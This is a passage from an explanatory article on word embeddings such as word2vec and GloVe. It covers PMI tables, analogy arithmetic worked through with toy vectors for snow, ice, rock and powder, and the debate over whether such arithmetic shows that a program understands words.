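# Word embeddings and understanding: what vector arithmetic on words such as snow, ice and powder does and does not show

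## What are word vectors, and why would anyone think they show understanding?

A word vector, or word embedding, is a list of numbers that represents a word. A program calculates the list from text alone, by tracking which words appear within a few words of each other (their co-occurrences). The program gets no pictures, dictionary definitions or temperature readings. Two well-known programs of this kind are word2vec, which Google researchers released in 2013, and GloVe, which followed a year later.

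Word vectors became famous because arithmetic on them gives sensible answers. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) reports that subtracting the vector for Spain from the vector for Madrid and adding the vector for France gives a result whose nearest word is Paris. Some people take results like this as evidence that a machine can learn what words mean just by processing text, while others see only patterns in how people use words.

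### Words and their neighbours

Word vectors rest on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words that occur in similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings. The hypothesis is about sixty years older than word2vec. Harris (1954), in *Distributional Structure*, developed it using the words oculist, eye-doctor and lawyer. Oculist and eye-doctor occur in almost the same sentences, apart from a few unusual ones that contain both. Lawyer occurs in some of those sentences but far from all, and rarely in ones about having one's eyes examined. Harris proposed a way to test this without asking about meaning. A researcher gives a speaker a sentence containing oculist, asks which words could replace it, and sees how often the speaker offers lawyer. Harris concluded that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution", where a word's distribution is the sum of the surroundings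 in which it occurs.

The British linguist J. R. Firth (1957) wrote in *Studies in Linguistic Analysis*, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps!" His example was the word "ass", which habitually follows "you silly" or "don't be such an". He counted this habit as one of the word's meanings. People who build word vectors have quoted the slogan ever since.

Harris and Firth both claimed less than the citations suggest. Harris thought that a word's neighbours could not fully define its meaning, and could only give a rough measure of how far two words differ. He also pointed out that the structure of a language differs in many respects from the structure of the physical world. Firth held that a word's habitual neighbours indicate part of its meaning. For example, "cows" goes with "milk" and "tigresses" does not. But he wanted linguists to study the whole situation in which people speak,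 including the objects and events around them. Word2vec is trained only on text, so Firth's work is poor support for the view that text is enough. In *What company do words keep?*, Brunila and LaViolette (2022) reread the two linguists closely and found that their theories of meaning are distinct and in many ways divergent, although textbooks cite them together.

There are good reasons to believe the hypothesis. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) ask the reader to imagine meeting the unknown word ongchoi in sentences saying that it is delicious sautéed with garlic, that it is superb over rice, and that its leaves go with salty sauces. Anyone who has seen spinach and chard in such sentences will correctly guess that ongchoi is a leafy green. Children seem to learn much of their vocabulary this way. In a later draft of the book, Jurafsky and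 Martin (2026) give an estimate that a child has to learn about seven to ten words a day to reach an adult's vocabulary by the age of twenty, and research suggests that most of this happens as a by-product of reading.

So a reader can learn the meaning of a word like "ongchoi" from text, but that reader has already eaten spinach and smelled garlic. Word2vec starts with random numbers for every word, including "garlic".

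### Snow, ice, rock and powder

A word can be represented by the words that appear near it. Snow often appears near cold, winter and melt, and also near words associated with loose material, such as drift and shovel. Ice also appears near words about cold and winter, but unlike snow it appears near hard and crack. Rock appears near hard and crack too, but not near the winter words. Powder appears near fine, grains and sprinkle. A simple vector for snow is a list with one position for each possible neighbouring word, recording how often that word appears near snow. Word2vec and GloVe compress this kind of information into much shorter lists, usually of 50 to 1,000 numbers, in which no single number has a clear interpretation.

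We can picture a vector as an arrow from a fixed starting point. Two numbers fix an arrow on a sheet of paper and three fix one in a room. Nobody can picture an arrow with 300 numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. The usual measure of how alike two words are is cosine similarity, which depends on how nearly their arrows point the same way. It runs from 1 (the same direction) through 0 (a right angle) to -1 (opposite directions). It ignores the length of the arrows because a common word co-occurs with more words, and more often, which makes its arrow longer whatever the word means. On this measure one would expect snow to be close to ice, because they share so many neighbouring words, and ice to be far from powder.

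The four words also differ in an orderly way. Call a feature that words share or lack an attribute. Two attributes, frozen and loose-grained, are enough to tell all four apart:

| | loose-grained | solid |
|---|---|---|
| **frozen** | snow | ice |
| **not frozen** | powder | rock |

Subtracting the vector for "ice" from the vector for "snow" gives the offset between them. Whatever the two words have in common, chiefly their wintry neighbouring words, mostly cancels out. The offset therefore roughly represents how "snow" differs from "ice", with more neighbours that go with loose material and fewer that go with solid lumps. Adding it to the vector for "rock" should, if all goes well, give a vector close to the one for "powder".

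The offset method answers "a is to b as c is to what?" by calculating b - a + c and picking the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the result. For "ice is to snow as rock is to powder", the calculation is snow - ice + rock. Another example is king - man + woman, which often gives a vector close to queen. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) still uses it as the standard example.

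The square of four words is an idealisation, because the words have more than one use. People write about baking powder and gunpowder, and skiers call fresh snow powder, so snow itself is one of powder's neighbours. Rock is also a kind of music. Word2vec and GloVe compute one vector per word and use it in every sentence, which is why people call such vectors static. Surdeanu and Valenzuela-Escárcega give the example of bank, which gets a single static vector for both the lender and the riverside. A language model can instead compute a contextual vector for a word in a particular sentence, so rock in a concert review has a different vector from rock in a report of a landslide.

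Static vectors are no longer the leading technology, but large language models still start from something very similar. A model first looks up a stored vector for each word or piece of a word in its input. Boleda (2026), in *Distributional Semantics*, describes these stored vectors as akin to word embeddings and in effect the model's lexicon. Each contains 4,096 numbers in Meta's Llama 3 and 12,288 in OpenAI's GPT-3. The model then recalculates each vector in stages, each time mixing in a weighted average of vectors from elsewhere in the text. Lecturers at UMass Amherst present this process as the repeated refinement of a word's vector. Teachers at Vassar College (2025) show why this matters with two sentences about a chicken that didn't cross the road, one because "it" was too tired and the other because "it" was too wide. A static vector for "it" is the same in both sentences, though "it"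 refers to the chicken in the first and the road in the second. Word2vec is therefore much simpler than a language model. This simplicity is useful for studying understanding, since one can trace the arithmetic back to co-occurrences, but conclusions about static vectors do not automatically apply to the larger systems.

### From arithmetic to understanding

The case that word vectors show understanding goes back to the makers of word2vec. Google's *Learning the meaning behind words* (2013), which announced the program to the public, said that word2vec "understands" that Paris and France are related in the same way as Berlin and Germany, and not in the same way as Madrid and Italy. As evidence, it included a chart in which the program had placed similar countries side by side and laid out their capitals in parallel. Its makers were most struck that the program had learned this only by processing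 a great many news articles, in which nobody had labelled any word as a capital city.

Mikolov and colleagues were a little more careful in the technical paper. They found that the vector for Germany plus the vector for capital is close to the vector for Berlin, and that Russia plus river is close to Volga River. They took this to suggest that basic mathematical operations on word vectors can yield "a non-obvious degree of language understanding".

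Spelled out, the reasoning has four steps:

1. Arithmetic on the vectors recovers a relation between words, such as that between a country and its capital.
2. Nobody programmed that relation into the software.
3. So the software learned what the words mean.
4. So the software understands the words.

How reliably the arithmetic recovers relations has to be measured. Nobody programmed the relations in, which matters because it rules out the possibility that an engineer typed in a list of capitals. But the relations did come from people. Journalists who knew that Paris is the capital of France wrote the articles, and their knowledge affected which words they put near each other. The program extracted a regularity from their writing. The dispute is over whether that regularity is a fact about two places or a habit of writing about them, and the absence of labels doesn't help to decide it.

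Whether word vectors show that a model has "learned what the words mean" depends on what one takes meaning to be. For the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, the meaning of a word is its use in the language, a view that Boleda puts at the centre of the distributional approach. Anyone who equates use with patterns of co-occurrence has only a short step to take from the vectors to meaning. Sahlgren (2008), in *The distributional hypothesis*, defends a similar view, that under the assumptions of the distributional approach, vectors of this kind are complete accounts of linguistic meaning. That claim depends heavily on those assumptions and on the restriction to linguistic meaning. Use in the ordinary sense also includes what people do with words, such as shouting "ice!" at a driver, and a collection of text preserves only the written part of that. And anyone who thinks the meaning of "snow" has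 to do with the cold white stuff outside will want to know how vectors built from text are connected to that stuff.

### Three claims inside one conclusion

"The software learned what the words mean" can mean at least three different things. It can mean that the vectors contain relations between words, that they contain facts about the things the words name, or, most ambitiously, that they are about those things. People on both sides switch between these claims, even though evidence for one can be worthless as evidence for another.

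Word vectors hold relations between words, in the sense that anyone who has the vectors can work out from them that snow is to ice roughly as powder is to rock. Analogy questions test this directly, and so do comparisons with human judgement. In one set of ratings that Jurafsky and Martin quote, people scored vanish and disappear 9.8 out of 10 for similarity and hole and agreement 0.3, and a researcher can check whether cosine similarities follow the same order. All of this evidence concerns relations between words, which can hold even when the things named do not exist. In an experiment by Levy and Goldberg that Jurafsky and Martin describe, the nearest neighbours of Hogwarts, the school in the Harry Potter books, were the names of other fictional schools, such as Sunnydale and Evernight.

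Whether word vectors carry facts about the things that words name is a separate question. For example, the fact that rock melts at a far higher temperature than ice has to be checked against measurements made outside the text. The usual test is a probe, a simple model trained to predict a property, such as latitude or temperature, from word vectors. If the probe also predicts well for words that were not in its training data, the vectors carry information about the property. This would be a real discovery about how much information about the world patterns of word use contain. It would not be enough for understanding, since a geology handbook also contains the melting points of rocks.

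If the vectors are about snow and ice, they refer to them. Reference is the relation between a word and the thing in the world that it names. Boleda gives the example of saying "The cat is sleeping" one afternoon in November 2025, when "the cat" referred to a particular animal called Lola. Grounding is whatever connects a system's symbols to the things they are about. For a person and the word snow, the connection presumably comes from seeing and touching snow, and from talking with people who have. The symbol grounding problem is the question of how a system that has only symbols could acquire such a connection. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask the same question about vectors in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They distinguish five meanings of grounding, including links to the senses and links between speakers, and argue that the problem concerns reference.

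Analogy scores cannot settle whether word vectors refer to anything, because the vectors would have the same geometry either way. Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Embeddings’ Encode What Words Mean* (2024) compares them to a map whose coordinates refer only to one another, unlike latitude and longitude, which pick out places on the Earth. On that view, language models cannot relate words to what they refer to. Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree, arguing that at least some large language models, especially those fine-tuned on human feedback, have the right causal and historical relations to the world. The disagreement is over what makes anything refer to anything, so the relevant evidence is how a system came to have its vectors and what connections that history gives it to actual snow. In July 2026, Boleda still considered the issue unresolved.

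Even an agreed answer about reference would not justify the word "understands". Coelho Mollo and Millière argue for grounding but take no position on whether language models understand language, or anything else. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) challenges this position by asking what is gained by establishing grounding if it is not evidence of understanding.

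## How does counting neighbouring words give snow, ice and powder their vectors?

Building word vectors starts with deciding how close two words must be to count as neighbours. This is usually done with a context window, a fixed number of words on either side of each word in the text. In the sentence "She shovelled fresh snow off the cold steps", a window of four words on each side makes every other word a neighbour of snow. With a window of two, the only neighbours are shovelled, fresh, off and the.

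The program slides the window along the whole text and keeps a tally in a co-occurrence table, which has a row for every word and a column for every possible neighbour. Each time cold turns up in the window around snow, the program adds one to the cell where the snow row meets the cold column. Jurafsky and Martin print some real tallies from Wikipedia, including these:

| | pie | sugar | data | computer |
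|---|---|---|---|---|
| **cherry** | 442 | 25 | 8 | 2 |
| **strawberry** | 60 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| **digital** | 5 | 4 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| **information** | 5 | 13 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

Each row is already a crude word vector. Jurafsky and Martin use only the pie, data and computer columns to calculate a cosine similarity of 0.996 between information and digital, and 0.018 between information and cherry.

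The size of the window affects what kind of similarity the vectors capture. Jurafsky and Martin report that with a window of two words on each side, the words nearest to Hogwarts were the names of other fictional schools. With a window of five, the nearest were Dumbledore, Malfoy and half-blood, which come from the same story but are not schools. Similarly, a wide window would tend to bring snow closer to skiing, and a narrow one would tend to bring it closer to sleet.

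### From counts to PMI

Raw counts mostly reflect how common the words are. "The" turns up near snow far more often than "cold" does, but it also turns up near rock and powder all the time, so it does little to tell them apart. A better question is whether two words co-occur more often than chance would predict. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, measures this:

PMI(w, c) = log₂ [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ]

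Here P(w, c) is the share of all word-and-neighbour pairs in the text that consist of the word w and the neighbour c. P(w) is the share in which w is the word, and P(c) is the share in which c is the neighbour. If w and c occurred independently, P(w, c) would equal P(w) × P(c), so the fraction would be 1 and its logarithm 0.

Suppose a text yields a million pairs, with snow as the word in 1,000 of them and cold as the neighbour in 2,000. By chance, the two would occur together in about 1,000 × 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 2 pairs. If they occur together in 8, that is four times as often as expected by chance, and the PMI is log₂ 4 = 2. Each extra point of PMI doubles this ratio, and a PMI of -1 means the pair occurs half as often as expected by chance.

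Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, credit Kenneth Church and Patrick Hanks with introducing PMI to language processing as a measure of association. Associated words need not be alike. Snow and cold have a high PMI because people mention them together, but one is a substance and the other a temperature. Likeness is found by comparing two words' whole rows in the table, which are presumably similar for snow and sleet.

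### A toy table for four words

The table below gives base-2 PMI values for the four words with three neighbours: cold, sprinkle and slab. All the numbers are invented.

| | cold | sprinkle | slab |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ice** | 2 | -1 | 1 |
| **snow** | 2 | 1 | -1 |
| **rock** | -1 | -1 | 1 |
| **powder** | -1 | 1 | -1 |

The vector for ice is (2, -1, 1), and the other rows of the table give the other vectors in the same way. The cosine similarity is 1/3 for snow and ice and about -0.94 for ice and powder, so the vectors for snow and ice are fairly close together, while those for ice and powder are almost opposite.

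To answer "ice is to snow as rock is to what?", calculate the offset first:

snow - ice = (2, 1, -1) - (2, -1, 1) = (0, 2, -2)

The two 2s for cold have cancelled. Adding rock gives:

(0, 2, -2) + (-1, -1, 1) = (-1, 1, -1)

This is exactly the vector for powder.

PMI is a logarithm, so subtracting one PMI from another amounts to dividing the underlying numbers. The 2 in the offset's sprinkle position therefore means that sprinkle is 2² = 4 times as likely to appear near snow as near ice, and the -2 means that slab is a quarter as likely. The sum is exact only because, in these invented numbers, powder and rock differ by the same two factors. In real text the factors would only roughly agree.

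### When powder means snow

Skiers call fresh snow powder, so in skiing texts the word appears near cold. If enough of these texts entered the collection to raise powder's PMI with cold from -1 to 1, and for simplicity its other two values stayed the same, its vector would become (1, 1, -1). The sum snow - ice + rock would still give (-1, 1, -1), but the cosine similarity between that target and powder would fall from 1 to 1/3. Powder would still be the best answer among the four toy words, but a real vocabulary has many more candidates. If flour had the (also invented) vector (-1, 2, -1), its cosine similarity with the target would be 0.94, and the offset method would return flour.

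Pooling the uses of a word averages the underlying probabilities, not their logarithms, so a minority use with a strong association can outweigh the rest. Suppose four fifths of the uses of powder co-occur with cold half as often as chance predicts, and the remaining fifth, about skiing, co-occur with it eight times as often as chance predicts. The average is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 8 = 2 times chance, which is a PMI of 1.

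The same pooling happens with every other use of the word. Old accounts of battles put powder near shot and musket, and advertisements for cosmetics put it near face and blush. A static vector combines all these uses in proportions that depend on the texts in the collection, so it may not match any one kind of powder well. This defect comes from giving the word a single vector, not from the arithmetic done with that vector.

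### Compressing the table

Levy and Goldberg counted neighbours in an English Wikipedia of 1.5 billion words and kept a vocabulary of 189,533 words, which makes a table of almost 36 billion cells. Giving each word 300 numbers as a word and another 300 as a neighbour would take only about 114 million numbers.

The toy table shows how such a saving is possible. Its slab column is the sprinkle column with the signs reversed, so it adds no information. Two numbers per word are enough, one for cold and one for looseness: ice (2, -1), snow (2, 1), rock (-1, -1) and powder (-1, 1). The neighbours get short vectors too: cold (1, 0), sprinkle (0, 1) and slab (0, -1). Each cell of the full table is the dot product of a word's vector and a neighbour's vector, found by multiplying them position by position and adding the results. For ice and slab this gives 2 × 0 + (-1) × (-1) = 1, as in the full table.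 Splitting a large table into two smaller ones like this is called matrix factorisation. The analogy still holds with the short vectors, since snow - ice + rock is (2, 1) - (2, -1) + (-1, -1) = (-1, 1), the vector for powder.

Real columns never duplicate each other so neatly, so compression loses some detail. A standard method, singular value decomposition (SVD), finds the short vectors that rebuild the table with the smallest total squared error. Losing detail can even help, because short vectors may merge columns for related words. Jurafsky and Martin point out that car and automobile are separate columns in the full table, so a word that often appears near car isn't counted as similar to one that often appears near automobile. Short vectors may capture that similarity.

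Linear compression also preserves sums and differences, so compressing the sum of two long vectors gives the sum of their compressed versions. Allen, Balažević and Hospedales (2019) show in *What the Vec?* that least-squares factorisation of the PMI table is linear in this sense. Word2vec's compression of PMI rows is slightly non-linear, so the argument holds only approximately for word2vec.

Pairs that never occur cause a further problem, because their probability is 0 and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. A common fix is positive PMI, which replaces every negative value with 0. Levy and Goldberg defend it by observing that people easily think of things that go with Canada, such as snow, but struggle to name things that don't, such as desert. The toy analogy still works with positive PMI. Ice becomes (2, 0, 1), snow (2, 1, 0), rock (0, 0, 1) and powder (0, 1, 0), and snow - ice + rock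 is again exactly powder.

### GloVe and the ratios for ice and steam

GloVe, short for Global Vectors, starts from the ratios that appeared in the offset between snow and ice. *GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) illustrates the idea with ice and steam, using a collection of 6 billion words. The table shows how often each of four words appeared per 100,000 neighbours of ice and of steam, and the ratio between the two probabilities.

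| | solid | gas | water | fashion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **near ice, per 100,000** | 19 | 6.6 | 300 | 1.7 |
| **near steam, per 100,000** | 2.2 | 78 | 220 | 1.8 |
| **ratio, ice to steam** | 8.9 | 0.085 | 1.36 | 0.96 |

Solid is 8.9 times as likely to appear near ice as near steam, and gas is about a twelfth as likely. Water and fashion have ratios close to 1, water because it is common near both words and fashion because it is rare near both. The ratios separate ice from steam more clearly than the raw probabilities do, since water is by far the most common of the four words near ice yet hardly distinguishes ice from steam. The base-2 logarithms of the ratios for solid, gas, water and fashion are roughly 3.2, -3.6, 0.4 and -0.1, which are the entries that the offset ice - steam would have in a PMI table.

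Pennington and colleagues wanted short vectors whose differences would carry these ratios. Write w(ice) for the vector of ice as a word and c(solid) for the vector of solid as a neighbour. The derivation goes as follows:

1. Some function F of the vectors for ice, steam and solid should give the ratio P(solid | ice) / P(solid | steam), where P(solid | ice) is the probability that a neighbour of ice is solid.
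2. F should depend on ice and steam only through the difference w(ice) - w(steam), so that the offset carries the contrast.
3. The ratio is a single number, so F should act on a single number, the dot product of that difference with c(solid).
4. A difference has to become a ratio, and the exponential function does this, because e^(a - b) = e^a / e^b. Taking logarithms, the dot product of w(ice) - w(steam) with c(solid) should equal log P(solid | ice) - log P(solid | steam).
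5. This holds if w(ice) · c(solid) = log P(solid | ice), and likewise for every other pair.

The probability P(solid | ice) is the count X(ice, solid) divided by the total count for ice. Its logarithm is therefore log X(ice, solid) minus a term that depends only on ice. GloVe moves that term into an adjustable number b(w) for each word and adds a matching b(c) for each neighbour, because which of two co-occurring words one calls the neighbour is arbitrary. The final equation is:

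w · c + b(w) + b(c) = log X(w, c)

Vectors of a few hundred numbers cannot satisfy this for every pair at once, so GloVe looks for the ones that come closest. It minimises the loss

J = Σ f(X(w, c)) × [ w · c + b(w) + b(c) - log X(w, c) ]²

where the sum runs over all pairs of words. The weight f(x) is (x/100)^(3/4) for counts below 100 and 1 for anything higher. A pair that occurs once gets a weight of about 0.03, because a single sighting may be an accident. A pair that never occurs gets a weight of 0, so the logarithm of 0 never enters the sum. Very common pairs count no more than pairs seen 100 times, which stops "the" from dominating the result. Pennington and colleagues chose the power 3/4 because it worked slightly better than 1.

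The resulting vectors gave correct answers to 75% of a standard set of analogy questions. In the second step of the derivation, Pennington and colleagues designed the equation so that differences between vectors would represent ratios, which matters when weighing this score. They did not discover that property, although the ratios themselves came from the text.

### Word2vec and its guessing game

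Word2vec reads through the text and adjusts the vectors as it goes, without building a table of counts. Most people use the version called skip-gram with negative sampling. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced skip-gram, which takes each word in turn and predicts the words in a window around it. The width of the window is picked at random each time, up to a maximum, so nearer words are used in training more often than distant ones.

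In its original form, the prediction requires a score for every word in the vocabulary at every step, and a vocabulary may hold anywhere from 100,000 to 10 million words. Negative sampling, which Mikolov and colleagues added later the same year, replaces this with a much cheaper task: telling real neighbours from random words. In the sentence about the steps, (snow, shovelled) is a real pair. The program also draws a few noise words from the vocabulary, say trumpet and senator, and forms the false pairs (snow, trumpet) and (snow, senator). It then estimates the probability that a pair is real as σ(w · c), where w is the vector for snow, c is the neighbour vector of the other word, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(-x)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For each real pair, training tries to increase

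log σ(w · c) + Σ log σ(-w · n)

where the sum runs over the k noise words n. The first term is high when the program gives the real pair a high probability, and the rest are high when it gives the false pairs low ones.

The vectors start as small random numbers, so every dot product is close to 0 and every probability is close to one half. The program then moves the vector for snow a little towards the neighbour vector for shovelled and a little away from those for trumpet and senator. The size of each move depends on the error, so if the program already gives (snow, shovelled) a probability of 0.95, it barely moves the vectors. Snow and ice can end up close without ever appearing together, because the program repeatedly moves both towards the neighbour vectors for cold, winter and melt as it processes billions of words.

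The program draws noise words in proportion to their frequency raised to the power 3/4, which makes rare words somewhat more likely to be drawn than their frequency alone would. If one word made up 99% of a text and another 1%, the rarer would supply about 3% of the noise. The program also skips many occurrences of very common words. With the formula and usual setting from Mikolov and colleagues, it would discard nearly 99% of the occurrences of a word that makes up 5% of the text, which is roughly the share of "the". They found that skipping common words made training two to ten times faster and improved the vectors of less frequent words.

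### The table inside word2vec

Levy and Goldberg proved in 2014 that skip-gram's ideal solution is a PMI table, although skip-gram is trained by reducing its prediction errors instead of by counting.

The proof considers one pair of words at a time, such as snow and cold. In the invented counts from before, snow is the word in 1,000 real pairs. If the program draws k = 5 noise words for every real pair, it draws 5,000 for snow. Cold accounts for 0.2% of all neighbours, so about 10 of these draws will be cold. (This assumes that the program draws noise words in proportion to their frequency; the 3/4 power changes the formula slightly.) Over the whole text, the program processes the pair (snow, cold) 8 times as a real pair and about 10 times as a false one. Its best estimate of the probability that the pair is real is therefore 8/18, or odds of 8 to 10.

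The function σ turns a dot product into a probability in such a way that the dot product is the logarithm of the odds. So the best dot product for snow and cold is log(8/10). The 8 is the real count, and the 10 is k times the count that chance predicts, which gives the general result:

w · c = PMI(w, c) - log k

In base 2, the shifted value for snow and cold is 2 - 2.32 = -0.32. (Word2vec uses natural logarithms, which only changes the scale.) The shift by log k doesn't affect offsets, because it is the same for every word and cancels in the subtraction. *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) relates skip-gram, GloVe and direct compression of the PMI table to the same matrix.

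Although word2vec learns by prediction, its ideal dot products depend only on how often each pair of words co-occurs, information that counting alone would provide. Two texts with the same co-occurrence counts would therefore have the same ideal solution, even if one was about snow falling on rocks and the other about rocks falling on snow.

The proof assumes that the vectors are long enough for every dot product to take its ideal value independently of the others, and in practice they aren't. Levy and Goldberg found that, with one noise word per real pair, skip-gram's value on its own objective was 31% away from the ideal with vectors of 100 numbers and 7% away with 1,000. Skip-gram can't fit every pair exactly, so it fits frequent pairs more closely, because errors on them affect the objective more. Plain SVD weights all cells equally. Levy and Goldberg suspected that this difference explained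 why skip-gram did better on analogies about grammar, such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest", which depend heavily on common words like "the" and "had".

### Which patterns come first

Levy and Goldberg's result left open which compressed version of the table word2vec learns. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked this out for a close relative of word2vec. They simplified the quantity that word2vec minimises, replacing it with an approximation that is accurate when the dot products are small, and they adjusted how much weight each pair of words gets. With these changes, training becomes an ordinary factorisation of a table whose entries are

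M(w, c) = [ P(w, c) - P(w)P(c) ] / ½[ P(w, c) + P(w)P(c) ]

M is the difference between the actual probability that two words occur together and the probability expected by chance, divided by the average of the two. It stays close to PMI for moderate associations. For snow and cold, which occur together four times as often as chance predicts, M is 1.2 and PMI in natural logarithms is 1.39. For pairs that never occur together, M is -2, its minimum, whereas PMI is minus infinity.

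The model learns this table one direction at a time. A direction here is a pattern across the whole vocabulary, with some words high on it and others low, and the model learns the strongest pattern first. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) found the same order in simple networks that learn the properties of living things. These networks learn the broad division between animals and plants before finer ones, such as that between birds and fish.

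The toy table contains two patterns, cold against not cold and loose against solid. The squared entries in the cold column add up to 10, and those in the other two columns together add up to 8, so cold is the stronger pattern and a model of this kind would learn it first. At that stage each word has only one number, which is 2 for ice and snow and -1 for rock and powder. Snow - ice + rock then gives -1, which fits rock and powder equally well. The model can solve the analogy only after it learns the second pattern.

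Karkada and colleagues trained their model on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, giving each word a vector of 200 numbers. The words closest to the first direction were names such as Jones, David and Frank. Those closest to the second included government and council, and those closest to the third included adjacent, located and north. These correspond to biography, government and geography, which are common topics on Wikipedia. A different collection of texts would presumably put other topics first. By about the hundredth direction, the closest words no longer had an obvious theme.

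The simplified model is a good stand-in for word2vec. On a standard set of analogy questions, limited to those whose words were all in its 10,000-word vocabulary, it answered 65.1% correctly, against 68.0% for word2vec. SVD scored 50.6% on the positive PMI table but only 8.4% on the raw PMI table, where pairs that rarely or never occur have the most influence on the result. The analysis applies only to models that use the same vector for a word whether it is the main word or a neighbour, and Karkada and colleagues did not test GloVe.

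They also found that the offset between two forms of a verb, such as went and going, depends mainly on a handful of directions, many of them related to history or change over time. As the model learns more directions, it first picks up those that carry the relation and then many more that only add noise, so the predicted vector moves away from the right answer. Analogy scores often stay high anyway, because the longer vectors also spread the words further apart. With fewer other words near the right answer, the offset method can pick it even when the predicted vector is some way off.

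## How well does the arithmetic solve analogies, and how much of the score is due to it?

The offset method always returns a word, because it picks the one nearest to the vector that the arithmetic predicts. An analogy score therefore depends both on how close the prediction comes to the right word and on which other words lie nearby. The first papers on the method treated the score as a measure of the arithmetic alone, but later researchers have tried to separate the two effects.

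### The scores that made the method famous

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, presented the offset method and its best-known example, king - man + woman. They took their vectors from a recurrent neural network, not from word2vec. They had trained this language model, which reads text one word at a time and predicts the next, on 320 million words of broadcast news.

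"Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations" (2013) tested word vectors on 8,000 questions about grammar, such as "see is to saw as return is to what?". The questions came from 100 common words in each of four groups (comparative adjectives, plural nouns, possessive nouns and basic verb forms), with each word matched at random with five others from its group. Only the exact word counted as correct, and the vocabulary held 82,000 words, so guessing would score a small fraction of one percent. The best vectors, with 1,600 numbers each, answered 39.6% of the questions correctly, with 62.2% on verbs, 29.2% on nouns and 23.9% on adjectives. Latent semantic analysis, an older technique that compresses counts of which words appear in which documents, reached 16.5% at best.

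The test for relations of meaning was an existing one that covers 79 relations. Each relation comes with a few example pairs, such as clothing and shirt, and the program has to rank several dozen other pairs, such as dish and bowl, by how well they fit. The program's rankings had an average correlation of 0.275 with the reference rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. This is weak agreement, but it beat the previous best score of 0.230, and nobody had trained the vectors on relations.

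In the same year Mikolov and his colleagues at Google published a larger set of 19,544 questions in 14 categories, which became the standard test. Pennington and colleagues' GloVe scored 75% on it in 2014, a record at the time, with 81.9% on the questions about people and places and 69.3% on those about grammar.

The overall score depends heavily on the mix of questions. Capital cities account for 5,030 of them, and another 2,467 ask which state an American city is in, so these two topics make up 38% of the test. Only 506 questions concern pairs such as boy and girl. Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016), in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, found that GloVe vectors answered 79.6% of all the questions correctly but averaged 67.8% when every category counted equally.

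### Three similarities in one sum

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, showed that the offset method is equivalent to adding and subtracting three ordinary word similarities. Scale every vector to length 1, as Mikolov, Yih and Zweig did. The dot product of two such vectors is their cosine similarity, so for any candidate word x:

x · (b - a + c) = cos(x, b) - cos(x, a) + cos(x, c)

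To answer "ice is to snow as rock is to what?", the method ranks candidate words by their cosine similarity with snow - ice + rock. If the word vectors all have length 1, this equals the candidate's similarity to snow, minus its similarity to ice, plus its similarity to rock, all divided by the length of snow - ice + rock. That length is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The method therefore favors words that are similar to snow and rock and dissimilar to ice.

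This makes the method less mysterious, and it also explains a common mistake. One large similarity can outweigh the other two. Levy and Goldberg give the question "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", with these similarities:

| | Mosul | Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| **similarity to England (added)** | 0.031 | 0.049 |
| **similarity to London (subtracted)** | 0.031 | 0.038 |
| **similarity to Baghdad (added)** | 0.244 | 0.206 |
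| **total** | 0.244 | 0.217 |

Iraq is slightly more similar to England than Mosul is, because Iraq and England are both countries, but Mosul gets the higher score because it is so similar to Baghdad. Levy and Goldberg instead multiplied the two similarities that should be high and divided by the one that should be low, which gives small similarities more weight. Iraq then scores 0.259 and Mosul 0.236.

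They took the similarities in the table from uncompressed positive PMI vectors, built from Wikipedia. Levy and Goldberg ran the same questions on these and on word2vec vectors of 600 numbers:

| | 8,000 grammar questions | Google's 19,544 questions |
|---|---|---|
| **word2vec, adding** | 54.0% | 62.7% |
| **uncompressed, adding** | 29.0% | 45.1% |
| **word2vec, multiplying** | 59.1% | 66.7% |
| **uncompressed, multiplying** | 56.8% | 68.2% |

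When analogies are solved by multiplying word similarities, co-occurrence count vectors and word2vec vectors score almost the same. The regularities that solve analogies are therefore already in the counts, and word2vec preserves them when it compresses the counts.

Another advantage of uncompressed vectors is that a person can interpret them. Levy and Goldberg found that the neighbouring words contributing most to the similarity between woman and queen were mainly the names of historical queens, such as Adeliza and Nzinga. For Berlin and Canberra, the list included embassy and consulate-general. In the data, the feature that a diagram labels "female" or "capital city" is a long list of such neighbours.

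The most direct test of the idea behind the offset method is to find the word d whose offset from c best matches the direction of the offset from a to b, ignoring closeness. When Levy and Goldberg tried this, word2vec's score on the Google questions fell from 62.7% to 14.5%. They explain that for "man is to woman as king is to what?", this search is likely to find something female but not necessarily royal.

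On the relation-ranking test, however, comparing directions worked better than the usual method, raising accuracy from 38.5% to 44.8%. In that test the program only ranks pairs that people have already put together, so it does not need to find a related word. Mikolov and his co-authors told Levy and Goldberg that their own 2013 result on this test had also come from comparing directions, though their paper does not mention it. The offsets do carry information about relations, but when a program must search a whole vocabulary, much of its success comes from the similarity between the answer and the words in the question.

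### The ban on the question's own words

The offset method, as usually run, excludes a, b and c as answers, although the formula b - a + c contains no such rule.

The toy vectors show what a difference this can make. In the invented table of PMI values, snow was (2, 1, -1), and snow - ice + rock landed exactly on powder. Suppose instead that snow was much closer to ice, with the (also invented) vector (2, -0.6, 0.6). The offset between snow and ice shrinks to (0, 0.4, -0.4), and the sum becomes:

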